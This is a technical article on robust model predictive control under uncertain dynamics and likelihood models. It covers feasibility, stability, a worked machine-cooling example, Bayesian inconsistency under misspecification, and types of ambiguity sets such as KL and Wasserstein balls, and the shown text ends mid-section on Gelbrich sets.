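# Robust model predictive control when the dynamics and likelihood models are uncertain

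## How model predictive control works and where its model enters

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a system, such as a chemical reactor or a car, by using a mathematical model to plan its near future. At every time step the controller computes a short plan, carries out only the first action, measures the result and computes a new plan. Engineers value MPC mainly because it handles limits directly, such as how far a valve can open or a temperature the system must not exceed. MPC computes the action only for the system's current state. Dynamic programming could in principle find the best action for every possible state in advance, but Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in the standard textbook *Model Predictive Control*, call this difficult or impossible for most problems once the state has a fair number of dimensions.

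Chemical plants and oil refineries have used MPC since the 1980s. It has since spread to power electronics and power system balancing, and some automated insulin pumps use it to set doses. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) lists hardware demonstrations of MPC on quadrotors, miniature racing cars, four-legged robots and a humanoid.

All of these controllers depend on a model. A proof that such a controller will respect a limit applies to the real system only if that system behaves as the model predicts. One remedy is to plan against a set of plausible models, called an ambiguity set, instead of a single one.

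### The loop and the problem it solves

At time k, the controller measures the state x(k), the numbers that describe the system's current condition. It then uses the model to predict the effect of a candidate sequence of N future inputs, where N is the horizon. A numerical solver searches for the sequence that minimizes the objective function while keeping every prediction within the limits. The controller applies the first input of that sequence, discards the rest, and starts again at time k + 1 from a new measurement.

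The dropped inputs were only predictions. The next plan may well differ from the old one because the measured state differs from the predicted one, or because the horizon now extends one step further.

Write x(i|k) for the state that the controller predicts, at time k, for i steps ahead, and u(i|k) for the matching planned input. The planning problem is then to minimise

ℓ(x(0|k), u(0|k)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1|k), u(N−1|k)) + Φ(x(N|k))

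subject to these conditions:

- x(0|k) = x(k): the plan starts from the measured state.
- x(i+1|k) = f(x(i|k), u(i|k)): each predicted state follows from the one before by the dynamics model f.
- x(i|k) lies in X and u(i|k) lies in U, the sets of permitted states and inputs.
- x(N|k) lies in X_f, the terminal set.

The stage cost ℓ penalizes each step, typically for distance from a target and for control effort. The terminal cost Φ accounts for what happens after the horizon ends. With a linear model, linear limits and a suitable quadratic cost, the optimization problem is a convex quadratic program, which can be solved quickly. With a nonlinear model, the problem is usually nonconvex, and the solver may return a plan that is only locally optimal.

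### Feasibility and stability

A controller that can find a plan now may be unable to find one a few steps later. Fink (2021), in *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control*, simulates a body whose position and speed are each limited to 10 and whose acceleration is limited to 20 in either direction. The body starts at position 7.3 with speed 10, and the controller plans five steps of 0.05 time units each. Stopping from that speed takes 0.5 time units, twice as long as the plan covers, so the controller brakes too late. The first five planning problems have solutions, but the sixth has none, and the solver stops with an error.

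Recursive feasibility rules this out, because it means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. Designers usually ensure it by choosing X_f so that, from any state inside it, some permitted input keeps the system inside it. Suppose a plan exists at time k and ends in X_f. The controller applies the first input, and if the model is exact, the system reaches the predicted state, so the remaining N − 1 inputs are still feasible. The new plan needs one more input at the end, and the choice of X_f ensures that a suitable one exists. A feasible plan therefore exists at time k + 1 and, by the same argument, at every later step. With such a terminal set, Fink's simulated body brakes at full force from the start and the problem stays feasible throughout. Fink cautions, though, that this starting state is on the edge of the feasible region, so a slight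 change in it could make the problem infeasible again.

Feasibility does not guarantee that a system settles at its target. Lee gives a counterexample with the dynamics x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k), where a > 1. Suppose the horizon is one step and the cost is ½qx² + ½ru², with no penalty on the next state. An input of zero minimizes this cost, so the controller chooses zero at every step and the state grows without bound. Adding a terminal cost of ½s times the square of the next state changes the optimal input to −as·x/(r + s). Each step then multiplies the state by ar/(r + s), so the state shrinks exactly when s > r(a − 1).

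The general condition has the same flavour. Inside X_f there must be a permitted input that keeps the system in X_f and lowers the terminal cost by at least the stage cost of that step:

Φ(f(x, u)) − Φ(x) ≤ −ℓ(x, u)

The shifted plan's total cost is lower than the old plan's by at least the stage cost of the step just taken, and the new optimal plan's cost is no higher than the shifted plan's. If V(x) denotes the optimal cost from state x, then V(x(k+1)) ≤ V(x(k)) − ℓ(x(k), u(k)). The optimal cost cannot go below zero, and it falls at each step whenever the state is away from the target. Under some regularity conditions, this forces the state towards the target. Control theorists call a function with this behaviour a Lyapunov function.

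Finding a good X_f and Φ is often hard, and Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* that simplifying this task tends to make the controller overly conservative. Their scheme uses neither. It extends the plan with a second segment whose costs are multiplied by λ, which replaces the terminal cost. Under a decrease condition near the target, they prove feasibility and stability for a region of starting states that grows with λ.

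All these arguments assume that the system reaches the state the plan predicted. If it doesn't, the shifted plan may be useless. Rawlings and colleagues warn that uncertainty can push the state out of the region where the planning problem has a solution.

### What the controller assumes about the disturbance

Adding a disturbance w(k) to the dynamics, so that x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), allows the system to deviate from its prediction. McAllister and Mohajerin Esfahani (2024) write in *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* that variants of MPC differ mainly in how they treat w.

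Nominal MPC sets w to zero and plans as if the model were exact. This works surprisingly well because each new measurement corrects part of the last error. In *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty*, Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024) proved that in a smooth problem without constraints, the performance lost by planning this way grows with the fourth power of the noise level. Halving a small noise level thus cuts the loss to about a sixteenth. Their numerical example shows that this relationship can fail when the state is constrained, which is the case that matters for safety.

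Rawlings and colleagues show that nominal MPC tolerates sufficiently small disturbances under suitable continuity conditions. They also give a two-dimensional system for which it tolerates none. In that example, the controller must end each two-step plan exactly at the target. Without disturbances, the state reaches the target in two steps from any start, but a constant disturbance, however small, makes the state grow without bound.

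Robust MPC assumes that w lies in a bounded set W and requires the constraints to hold for every w in W. The 2026 review *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* distinguishes two main forms. Min–max MPC optimises against the worst sequence of disturbances. Tube-based MPC plans one central trajectory, surrounds it with a region wide enough to contain every possible error, and uses feedback to keep the real state inside that region. The central trajectory must therefore satisfy stricter limits than the real state, which is called constraint tightening. The constraints are no longer guaranteed to hold if a disturbance falls outside W.

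Stochastic MPC assumes that w follows one probability distribution. It usually minimises the expected cost, and it may replace a hard limit with a chance constraint, which permits a violation with at most a stated probability. Lee notes that limiting this probability at each step does not impose the same limit over a whole run. If each step has an independent 5 per cent chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 20 steps is about 64 per cent. Engineers also often estimate the distribution from limited data, so it may be inaccurate. Distributionally robust MPC therefore plans for the worst distribution in a set.

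### A cooling example

A machine heats up as it runs, and a cooler holds it back. Let x be the temperature excess over some reference level, with

x(k+1) = x(k) + 2 − θu(k) + w(k)

The machine adds 2 units of heat per step. The controller chooses the cooling effort u between 0 and 4, the disturbance w lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and the excess must stay at or below 10. The parameter θ is 1 if the cooler is healthy and 0.6 if it is degraded. Cooling uses energy, so the controller cools as little as it can under its assumptions.

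Suppose x = 9.5. A controller that assumes a healthy cooler and guards only against w must satisfy 9.5 + 2 − u + 0.3 ≤ 10, which gives u = 1.8. If the cooler is degraded, this u removes only 1.08 units and the temperature can reach 10.72. To stay within the limit whether the cooler is healthy or degraded, the controller needs 0.6u ≥ 1.8, so u = 3. The table also includes a nominal controller and a stochastic one. The stochastic controller assumes that w is uniform over its range and accepts a 10 per cent chance of exceeding the limit.

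| Controller's assumptions at x = 9.5 | Cooling u | Highest next x, healthy | Highest next x, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal: θ = 1, w = 0 | 1.50 | 10.30 | 10.90 |
| Stochastic: θ = 1, w uniform | 1.74 | 10.06 | 10.76 |
| Robust to w only: θ = 1 | 1.80 | 10.00 | 10.72 |
| Robust to w and θ | 3.00 | 8.80 | 10.00 |

The first three rows differ little, and all of them fail badly in the last column, so handling the disturbance carefully does not make up for a wrong θ.

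Replanning does not keep the temperature within the limit either. Suppose the cooler is degraded, w is zero throughout, and the controller still guards only against w. The limit applies only to future states, so the optimization can still be solved after an overshoot. The controller raises its effort at each step, from 1.8 to 2.72 and then 3.09, while the temperature climbs to 10.42, 10.79 and 10.94. The temperature settles at about 11.03, permanently over the limit, even though the model predicts at every step that the next reading will be within it.

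At full effort, the degraded cooler removes 2.4 units per step, more than the 2.3 that the machine and the worst disturbance add together. So whenever x is at or below 10, some input keeps it there with either cooler, and a controller that plans for both always has a feasible plan. The controller could instead assume a healthy cooler and treat the degraded cooler's shortfall as part of w, which could then be as large as 1.9. This is also safe, but at x = 9.5 it requires u = 3.4 instead of 3, because it doesn't account for how the shortfall depends on u.

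### From a dynamics model to a likelihood

A better reason to keep θ and w apart is that θ stays the same while the disturbance is new at every step, so measurements can reveal θ. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees*, build their controller around the distinction between epistemic uncertainty about θ, which data can reduce, and the aleatoric randomness of w, which remains even when the model is known.

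Learning about θ takes two ingredients besides the dynamics model. The first is a prior, a probability for each value of θ before the data arrive. The second is a probability density p for the disturbance. Suppose, as in the cooling example, that the disturbance simply adds to the prediction. For a given θ, the density of the next state is then

q(x(k+1); θ, x(k), u(k)) = p(x(k+1) − [x(k) + 2 − θu(k)])

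For a given θ, q is the probability of a disturbance equal to the measured temperature minus the predicted one. Once the measurement is in, x(k+1) is fixed and q becomes a function of θ alone, called the likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one, which gives the posterior. The posterior serves as the prior for the next step.

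Suppose x = 8, u = 1 and the measured next value is 9.15. The model predicts 9.0 for a healthy cooler and 9.4 for a degraded one, so the disturbance must have been 0.15 if the cooler is healthy and −0.25 if it is degraded. If w is uniform over its range, both disturbances are equally probable, and the measurement doesn't change the controller's belief about which cooler it has. If the density of w is a triangle with its peak at zero, the first disturbance is three times as probable as the second, and a prior of 50 per cent for "healthy" becomes a posterior of 75 per cent. A controller that is robust to w would plan identically under either density because both have the same bounds, but the inference about θ depends on the density's shape within those bounds.

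How much a measurement reveals about the cooler also depends on the action. With u = 0, healthy and degraded coolers produce the same temperatures, so no measurement can tell them apart. With u = 1.8 at x = 9.5, a healthy cooler leads to a reading between 9.4 and 10.0, and a degraded one to a reading between 10.12 and 10.72. A single measurement is then enough to tell them apart, but if the cooler is degraded, that reading is already over the limit.

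## Why a single likelihood may not support a safety guarantee

A controller that learns while it runs uses its disturbance model twice. The model determines how much room each plan leaves below a limit, and it also determines what the controller infers from each measurement. An error in it can therefore spoil the plan and the learning together. The argument for planning with a set of models has four premises and a conclusion:

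1. A safety guarantee holds for the real system only if the model is adequate.
2. A learned model comes from finite data, which engineers gathered in some operating region.
3. The optimiser may steer the system to where the model is wrong.
4. Bayesian updating can grow confident in a wrong model.
5. So the guarantee should cover a set of models.

### How much error feedback can absorb

A model can be adequate without being exact, since even nominal MPC tolerates small enough disturbances under suitable continuity conditions. In *Inherently robust suboptimal nonlinear MPC*, Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright proved a version of this result that also covers measurement errors and solvers that never find the best plan. *The inherent robustness of constrained linear model predictive control* shows that MPC for a constrained linear system has this robustness if the plant is stable without control,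 zero input is always a permitted plan, and the objective penalises control effort heavily enough. In *On The Inherent Distributional Robustness of Stochastic and Nominal Model Predictive Control*, McAllister and Rawlings give conditions under which stochastic MPC also tolerates some error in its assumed distribution. They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

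The model error that a controller can tolerate can be very small. In 1978 the control engineer John Doyle proved that linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controllers have no guaranteed margin for error. An LQG controller assumes a linear model, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. It estimates the state from noisy measurements with a Kalman filter and feeds that estimate back. MPC with the same model, filter and cost, and a matching terminal cost, reduces to the discrete-time version of this controller when no constraint is active. If the controller can measure the state exactly, it has generous margins, and the loop stays stable even if the actuator has little more than half its modelled strength. Engineers had wondered whether some such guarantee still holds when the controller relies on the filter's estimate.

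Doyle's counterexample has two states and one actuator, whose true strength is m times the modelled one. Let q be the weight on the state in the cost and σ the intensity of the noise that drives the system, and define f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The loop can be stable only if

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0 and 1 + (1 − m)df > 0

The second condition requires m < 1 + 1/(df). With q = σ = 1, an actuator 6 per cent stronger than modelled destabilises the loop. With q = σ = 10,000, an excess of about 0.01 per cent does so. Each design still tolerates some error, so the result doesn't contradict the theorems above. But optimality guarantees no particular margin, so engineers must check every design separately. Doyle also noted a common piece of control folklore, that lowering the penalty on control effort or assuming more noise makes a design less sensitive. In this example, both changes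 shrink the margin.

A stable controller can also be unsafe. The cooling controller that assumes a healthy cooler remains stable with a degraded one, but the temperature settles at 11.03, above the limit of 10. A common remedy is to add the model's last prediction error to the next prediction. Starting from 9.5 with w at zero, this controller also begins with u = 1.8, and the temperature reaches 10.42. The next readings are 10.36 and 9.96, after which the temperature settles at 9.7. On the way, the controller also commands an effort of 4.03, slightly more than the cooler can deliver. Feedback therefore removes the permanent overshoot, but only after two readings above the limit. Whether this temporary overshoot is tolerable depends on what happens to the machine above 10.

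### Where the data came from and where the plan goes

More data helps only if it is relevant to the conditions the controller will face. Suppose a worn cooler removes one unit of heat per unit of effort u up to u = 1, but only 0.6 units per unit of effort beyond that. Records from quiet periods, when u never exceeds 1, fit the healthy model perfectly. Ten times as many such records would make an engineer more confident that θ = 1 without providing any information about what happens at u = 1.8. If the temperature reaches 9.5 and the controller chooses u = 1.8, the cooler removes 1.48 units and the next reading can be as high as 10.32.

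A controller that plans for both θ = 1 and θ = 0.6 would be safe here. Neither value describes the worn cooler, but the plan only requires the cooler to remove at least 0.6u, which it always does. A set of models can therefore protect against a model outside it, provided the set contains one that is at least as bad.

The third premise is about why a controller would leave the familiar region. One reason is that optimal plans tend to run up against limits. The cooling controller uses as little effort as its model permits, so when the limit binds, any overestimate of the cooler's strength reduces the margin that the plan needed.

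A second reason is that the optimiser is more likely to choose a plan if a model error makes its cost look lower than it is. Suppose that ten plans have the same true cost and that the model misjudges each of them independently, with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the model will underestimate the cost of the plan that looks best by about 1.5. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025) discusses this effect, known as the optimiser's curse, for decisions that turn out worse than the chosen distributions predicted, with experiments on stock ordering and investment portfolios. The effect may be weaker in MPC because neighbouring plans share most of their errors, and it has little scope when the controller holds the plant near a well-studied operating point. How often the optimiser chooses a plan because of a model error depends on the plant.

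### What a single predictive distribution hides

A predictive distribution averages over the epistemic uncertainty about θ and the aleatoric randomness of w, so it does not show how much of the risk more data could remove. Suppose the cooling controller is 95 per cent sure that the cooler is healthy and applies u = 1.8 at x = 9.5. The temperature then passes the limit only if the cooler is degraded, so the predicted probability of a violation is 5 per cent. The probability is also 5 per cent for a healthy cooler that loses power at random in one step out of twenty. A single reading would settle the first case, because the machine either always overheats under this treatment or never does, whereas in the second case it will overheat occasionally whatever the controller learns.

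A Bayesian controller can distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by keeping its posterior over θ separate from its density for w, as the controller of Li and colleagues does. It loses the distinction only when it averages the two into one prediction. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023) therefore go too far in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* when they conclude that one distribution can express only aleatoric uncertainty. But a single posterior does omit doubt about the prior it started from, and there may be no good grounds for choosing 95 per cent rather than 80. If the engineer accepts every prior between those values, the probability of a violation ranges from 5 to 20 per cent, and the largest value is called its upper probability.

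The usual Bayesian reply is a hierarchical model, which puts a prior on the prior. With equal weight on 80 and 95 per cent, the probability that the cooler is healthy becomes 87.5 per cent and the probability of a violation 12.5 per cent. For this decision, the hierarchy is equivalent to another precise prior, and it no longer represents the engineer's reluctance to choose one. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues prefer credal sets, which are closed, convex sets of distributions, partly for philosophical reasons of this kind. However, the hierarchy has a practical advantage if the engineer has records from hundreds of similar coolers, because it can be used to estimate how common degraded ones are, and a precise probability is then justified.

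### How Bayesian updating becomes confident in a wrong model

Neither kind of prior helps if every likelihood considered is wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) begins with a Bayesian who believes that a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8 and gives each an equal prior. The coin is actually fair, so both models are equally bad. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses there is about a 37 per cent chance that the number of heads differs from 50 by at least five, in which case the posterior favours one of the two wrong models by at least a million to one.

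The same can happen to the cooling controller. Suppose the true θ is 0.8, halfway between the two values in its model, and the controller uses a Normal density with standard deviation 0.15 for w. At u = 2.5 the temperature holds steady on average. The healthy model predicts a fall of 0.5 and the degraded one a rise of 0.5, so they are equally wrong, and the posterior favours one or the other by chance. A disturbance of −0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of "healthy" by about 85. Disturbances that add up to −0.3 over a few readings, which is not unusual, multiply them by about 600,000. A controller that relies on this posterior will apply 1.8 at x = 9.5 and remove only 1.44 units, so the temperature could reach 10.36.

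A hard bound on w would have let the controller detect that both models were wrong. If w is known to lie between −0.3 and 0.3, any reading at u = 2.5 with a disturbance smaller than 0.2 in magnitude contradicts both models. The Normal density is never zero, so under it no reading can rule out either model.

A realistic model class contains more than two candidates, and statisticians have long expected that, with enough data, Bayes' rule would at least settle on the best of them. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) tested this with linear regression. The output depended on four of fifty possible inputs, each with a coefficient of 0.1. For each data point, they tossed a fair coin. On tails, they drew random inputs and added Gaussian noise to the output. On heads, they set all inputs and the output to exactly zero. The Bayesian learner averaged over linear models of different sizes, with a prior that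 favoured small ones. The candidates included the correct linear function, and the learner's only mistake was to assume the same noise level for every data point.

The learner did very well when the noise really was constant. With the mixed data, it put its weight on models with more and more superfluous inputs. Up to about 100 data points, its squared prediction error was roughly three times the best achievable, according to the 2014 version, and it underestimated that error. It recovered only at much larger sample sizes. The mistaken assumption about the noise therefore led the learner to the wrong function, which for a controller would mean the wrong dynamics.

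This happens because Bayes' rule gives more weight to candidates that jointly predict the data's distribution well. Half the data points were exactly at zero. Each candidate has only one noise level, but an average over many overfitted candidates can be nearly certain at zero and vague elsewhere. The average therefore scores better than the best candidate, although the functions in it are poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. At about 90 data points, the average had beaten the best candidate by a margin that had a probability below e⁻³⁰ under the learner's own assumptions, so an engineer who monitored that score would have known that something was wrong.

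Their repair slows the learning down. It raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying by the prior:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. The SafeBayes algorithm tries a range of values between 1 and 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and scores how well the individual models in the current posterior predict the next point, on average. It then keeps the η with the best total score. One version of the algorithm scores single models drawn from the posterior, and the other scores the model at the posterior's average parameters, so neither rewards hypercompression. In one variant of the experiment, the algorithm chose an η of about 0.4. SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes on the mixed data and nearly as well when the model was correct. Choosing η by ordinary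 Bayesian methods failed.

A lower learning rate cannot make up for the lack of a good model. In the cooling example, η = 0.4 reduces the factor of 600,000 to about 200, but the controller still assigns a very high probability to the cooler being healthy when it isn't. Grünwald and van Ommen also say in their supplementary material that SafeBayes cannot solve some misspecification problems.

The experiment also has limits as evidence about control. Grünwald and van Ommen call their data "evilly chosen" and present the inconsistency as an experimental finding, since they could test only finitely many models and data points. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved inconsistency, but for a more artificial classification problem. Rianne de Heide later found the overfitting in real records of daily temperatures at Seattle airport and of air pollution in London. The data points in the regression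 experiment were independent, whereas a controller's actions affect what it measures next, so the effect could be larger or smaller in control.

### Whether a richer model would be enough

If the model is too narrow, widening it sometimes fixes the problem. A Bayesian who allows every probability of heads between 0.2 and 0.8 will soon learn that the coin is fair. A cooling controller that allows every θ between 0.6 and 1 will settle on an estimate near 0.8. If the regression learner had allowed the noise level to depend on the inputs in the right way, its model would have been correct and standard theory would have applied.

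But extra freedom in the model helps only if it relaxes the assumption that is wrong. When Grünwald and van Ommen doubled the number of candidate inputs from 50 to 100, recovery took longer, because this enlarged the choice of functions and left the faulty noise assumption unchanged. Changing the prior mostly didn't help either. One standard prior worked when half the points were noiseless but failed when that share rose slightly. A model class that contains every mixture of its own densities would solve the problem in general, but for Gaussian regression this means allowing mixtures of arbitrarily many Gaussians as the noise, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

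A richer model is therefore a credible alternative to an ambiguity set when the engineer knows which assumption is doubtful and has data that can test it. The worn cooler's records only cover u below 1, however, so even a model with a bend in the right place would have to take the slope beyond the bend from its prior.

### The step from one likelihood to a set

Caprio, Sale and colleagues (2023) extend Bayes' rule to sets of priors and likelihoods in *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities*, and apply this reasoning to MPC. They give two reasons for using more than one likelihood. One is the inconsistency that Grünwald and van Ommen found. The other is that a single Normal likelihood is suitable only while a process is stable, and control of chemical plants, refineries and power systems has to allow for sudden instability.

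An unstable linear system with Normal noise still has Normal one-step predictions, so instability alone doesn't rule out a Normal likelihood. But a sudden fault can change the dynamics and the size of the noise at the same time, and a likelihood fitted to steady operation will then be wrong. Caprio, Sale and colleagues assert this without testing it on a controller, and leave the application to MPC for future work.

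Inconsistency, the first reason, is grounds for distrusting a single wrong likelihood, but it does not by itself justify using a set of likelihoods. Grünwald and van Ommen responded to it by changing the learning rate instead. If every likelihood in a set is wrong, applying Bayes' rule to each may produce only wrong posteriors. Dellaporta and colleagues give an example with Normal data in which 20 per cent of the points are outliers, which pull the standard Bayesian prediction away from the truth. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, is 0.38 between the prediction and the true distribution, but 0.18 between the prediction and a clearly wrong one. As a set built around that prediction grows, it therefore includes the wrong distribution well before the true one. To address this, Dellaporta and colleagues centre their set on an estimate that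 is less sensitive to outliers.

If a plan respects the limits under every model in a set, it also respects them in reality whenever the true model is in the set or brings the system no closer to violating them than some model in the set does. This condition is easier to meet than requiring one particular model to be right. The argument leaves open which set to use, how an engineer could know that it is large enough, and whether a well-tested single model is adequate for a given plant.

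Planning for the worst case can also hurt performance. In *Adaptive Robust Control Under Model Uncertainty*, Bielecki, Chen and colleagues (2017) repeat an older warning that a worst-case controller performs well if the true model is the worst one but may perform very badly if the true model is close to the best. They also point out that the lowest achievable worst-case cost is at least as high as the lowest achievable average cost under any prior on the same models. A controller that always plans against the original set of models also makes no use of the information its measurements provide about the true model.

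In the cooling example, the performance loss from caution is modest. At x = 9.5, the cautious controller applies 3 units of effort where 1.8 would be enough for a healthy cooler. In the long run, though, a healthy cooler must remove 2 units of heat per step under either controller, so the average effort is the same and the machine settles at 8.9 instead of 9.7. If the engineer enlarges the set slightly to protect against θ = 0.5, the controller must allow for a cooler that removes only 2 units per step at full effort, while the machine and the worst disturbance add 2.3. When the temperature is above 9.7, no input can then guarantee that the next reading stays within the limit.

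## Kinds of ambiguity set and what each one contains

A control problem can have several sources of uncertainty, and a set of models that covers one may not cover the others. The cooling example has four: the parameter θ, the distribution of the disturbance w, the observation likelihood and the prior.

### What the controller is unsure about

A set of values for θ, such as {0.6, 1}, changes the plan directly. At x = 9.5, it raises the required cooling effort from 1.8 to 3.

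The distribution of w affects the plan under a chance constraint but not under a hard limit, where only the largest possible disturbance matters. With the earlier limit of 10 per cent, a healthy cooler needs u = 1.74 if w is uniform, but only 1.67 if the density of w is a triangle with its peak at zero. If the controller must allow for every distribution of w on [−0.3, 0.3], u must again be 1.8. Even this set of distributions does not cover a degraded cooler.

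The observation likelihood determines what the controller learns. With an exact thermometer, the likelihood depends only on the density of w, and uncertainty about the shape of that density does not change the robust plan. A real thermometer also has measurement error. If that error can reach 0.2, a reading of 9.5 may come from a true temperature of 9.7. The controller then needs u = 2 for a healthy cooler and 3.33 for a degraded one, so the observation model also affects the plan.

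A set of priors for θ does not change the plan for a hard limit as long as both coolers remain possible. The set matters when the controller acts on probabilities. With the earlier reading of 9.15 and priors for "healthy" from 80 to 95 per cent, the triangular density gives posteriors from 92 to 98 per cent. If the engineer also accepts the uniform density, the posteriors range from 80 to 98 per cent.

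### Bounds, contamination and moments

Suppose the engineer has recorded ten disturbances, two each of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The empirical distribution, P̂, gives each value a probability of 0.2 and has mean 0 and variance 0.02. The largest possible disturbance, 0.3, does not appear in the records, so it is a useful test of what each set contains.

The simplest set is a bounded one, such as 0.6 ≤ θ ≤ 1. Its size is the width of the interval, and it contains 0.8 but not 0.5. For a disturbance, the counterpart is the set of all distributions whose outcomes lie in W. If W runs from −0.3 to 0.3, this set contains the distribution that always produces 0.3 but excludes every Normal distribution, because a Normal variable has no bounds. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) note that planning for the worst expected loss over this set is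 the same as classical robust optimisation. The expected loss cannot exceed the worst possible loss, and it equals that loss under the distribution that always produces the worst outcome.

An ε-contamination set consists of all mixtures

P = (1 − ε)P̂ + εQ

where Q may be any distribution on W. The statistician Peter Huber introduced this model in the 1960s to describe data with outliers. Its size is ε. With ε = 0.1, the set contains a distribution in which 0.3 has a probability of 10 per cent and each recorded value has 18 per cent. It excludes any distribution in which −0.2 never occurs, since every recorded value must keep at least nine tenths of its probability. For the same reason it excludes the recorded distribution shifted upwards by just 0.01. The upper probability of an event A is (1 − ε)P̂(A) + ε, unless A is impossible. A closely related set is the total variation ball, which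 lets the probability of every event differ from its value under P̂ by at most r. With r = 0.1 it contains the whole contamination set, and it also allows the probability of −0.2 to fall from 20 to 10 per cent.

Moment sets constrain averages instead. The Chebyshev set contains every distribution with a given mean μ and variance σ², or a given covariance matrix if the disturbance has several components. With μ = 0, σ² = 0.02 and the bounds of ±0.3, it contains the distribution that produces 0.3 with probability 2/11 and −1/15 otherwise. It excludes the uniform distribution, whose variance is 0.03. Since engineers must estimate moments from data, Delage and Ye proposed a looser version, which for a single variable requires

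(E[w] − μ̂)² ≤ γ₁σ̂² and E[(w − μ̂)²] ≤ γ₂σ̂²

The size parameters are γ₁ ≥ 0 and γ₂ ≥ 1, and γ₂ = 1.5 is just enough to let the uniform distribution in.

Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same moments, so sets defined by moments always include some distributions that ample data would rule out. These sets can also make a controller too cautious. If the cooling controller knows only the mean and variance of w, a 10 per cent chance constraint forces it to allow for a disturbance of 0.42. It then needs u = 1.92, more than the 1.8 it would need to meet a hard limit if it knew only the bounds.

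### Relative-entropy balls and outcomes nobody has recorded

Relative entropy is another name for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions over a list of outcomes, the ball of radius r around P̂ contains every P with

KL(P, P̂) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/p̂ᵢ) ≤ r

With a radius of r = 0.11, the ambiguity set contains a distribution that raises one probability from 20 to 40 per cent and reduces the others in proportion. Raising it to 50 per cent would need a radius of 0.22.

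A KL ball of any radius excludes a disturbance of 0.3, because that disturbance has zero probability in the records and any positive pᵢ would make the ratio pᵢ/p̂ᵢ, and therefore the divergence, infinite. A KL ball around an empirical distribution can therefore only reweight outcomes that have already occurred. A controller that keeps a healthy machine within the limit for every outcome possible under this set will plan for disturbances of at most 0.2 and choose u = 1.7. If a disturbance of 0.3 then occurs, the temperature reaches 10.1.

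Relative entropy is one of the φ-divergences, which have the form Σ p̂ᵢφ(pᵢ/p̂ᵢ) for a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives φ(t) = t log t for relative entropy and φ(t) = (t − 1)² for the χ²-divergence. In both, φ(t)/t grows without limit as t increases, which excludes unrecorded outcomes. Total variation, with φ(t) = ½|t − 1|, allows these outcomes because it penalises them only in proportion to their probability.

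Reversing the arguments gives a different set, defined by KL(P̂, P) ≤ r, whose distributions keep every recorded value possible but may also allow new ones. With r = 0.11, it includes the contaminated distribution that gives 0.3 a probability of 10 per cent. Kuhn and colleagues call this a likelihood ambiguity set because, for discrete outcomes, it contains exactly the distributions under which the recorded data have at least a given likelihood. Despite the name, it is a set of distributions for w and need not represent uncertainty about the observation model.

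The exclusion of 0.3 comes from combining relative entropy with an empirical distribution. If the engineer instead centres the ball on a uniform density over the whole range, the ball excludes no disturbance in that range. A chance constraint over such a ball is equivalent to an ordinary one with a stricter probability limit. With r = 0.05, a limit of 10 per cent becomes about 3 per cent under the uniform density, and the cooling effort rises from 1.74 to 1.78.

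### Wasserstein balls

The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart outcomes are. Think of P̂ as a pile of sand that someone must reshape into P. A transport plan γ specifies how much sand moves from each place to each other place, and

W_p(P, P̂) = minimum over γ of (E_γ[|Z − Ẑ|ᵖ])^(1/p)

where Ẑ is the starting point of a grain and Z its destination. With p = 1, the distance is the average distance moved under the best plan. The ambiguity set contains all P within a radius r.

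Moving half the probability at 0.2 to the unrecorded value 0.3 shifts 0.1 of the total probability by 0.1, so the new distribution is at a distance of 0.01 from the recorded one. A ball of radius 0.04 around the recorded distribution contains distributions that give 0.3 a probability of up to 30 per cent. It also contains the uniform distribution, which is at a distance of 0.037. It excludes the recorded distribution shifted upwards by 0.05, because that moves all the probability by more than the radius.

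*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes the same contrast for software that learns from an expert's behaviour. Early in training, the learner often visits states that the expert never visited. Relative entropy may then be undefined, but transport distance still measures how far apart the two behaviours are. That distance depends on the chosen cost of moving from one outcome to another. The choice is easy for a disturbance in temperature alone, but if a disturbance combines temperature and pressure, someone must decide how many degrees count as much as one bar.

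A W₁ ball also needs separate bounds to support a hard limit. Gim, Yang and Kim (2026), in *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control*, observe that a fraction 1/n of the probability can move by n times the radius without leaving the ball. With a radius of 0.04, a disturbance more than 4 units above the records can therefore have a small positive probability. A larger p penalises long moves more heavily, so in a W₂ ball of the same radius 1 per cent of the probability can move by only 0.4. With infinite p, no probability can move further than the radius, so the largest disturbance is 0.24.

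### Gelbrich and Sinkhorn sets

The Gelbrich distance compares only means and covariance matrices:

G² = ‖μ − μ̂‖² + tr(Σ + Σ̂ − 2(Σ̂^½ Σ Σ̂^½)^½)

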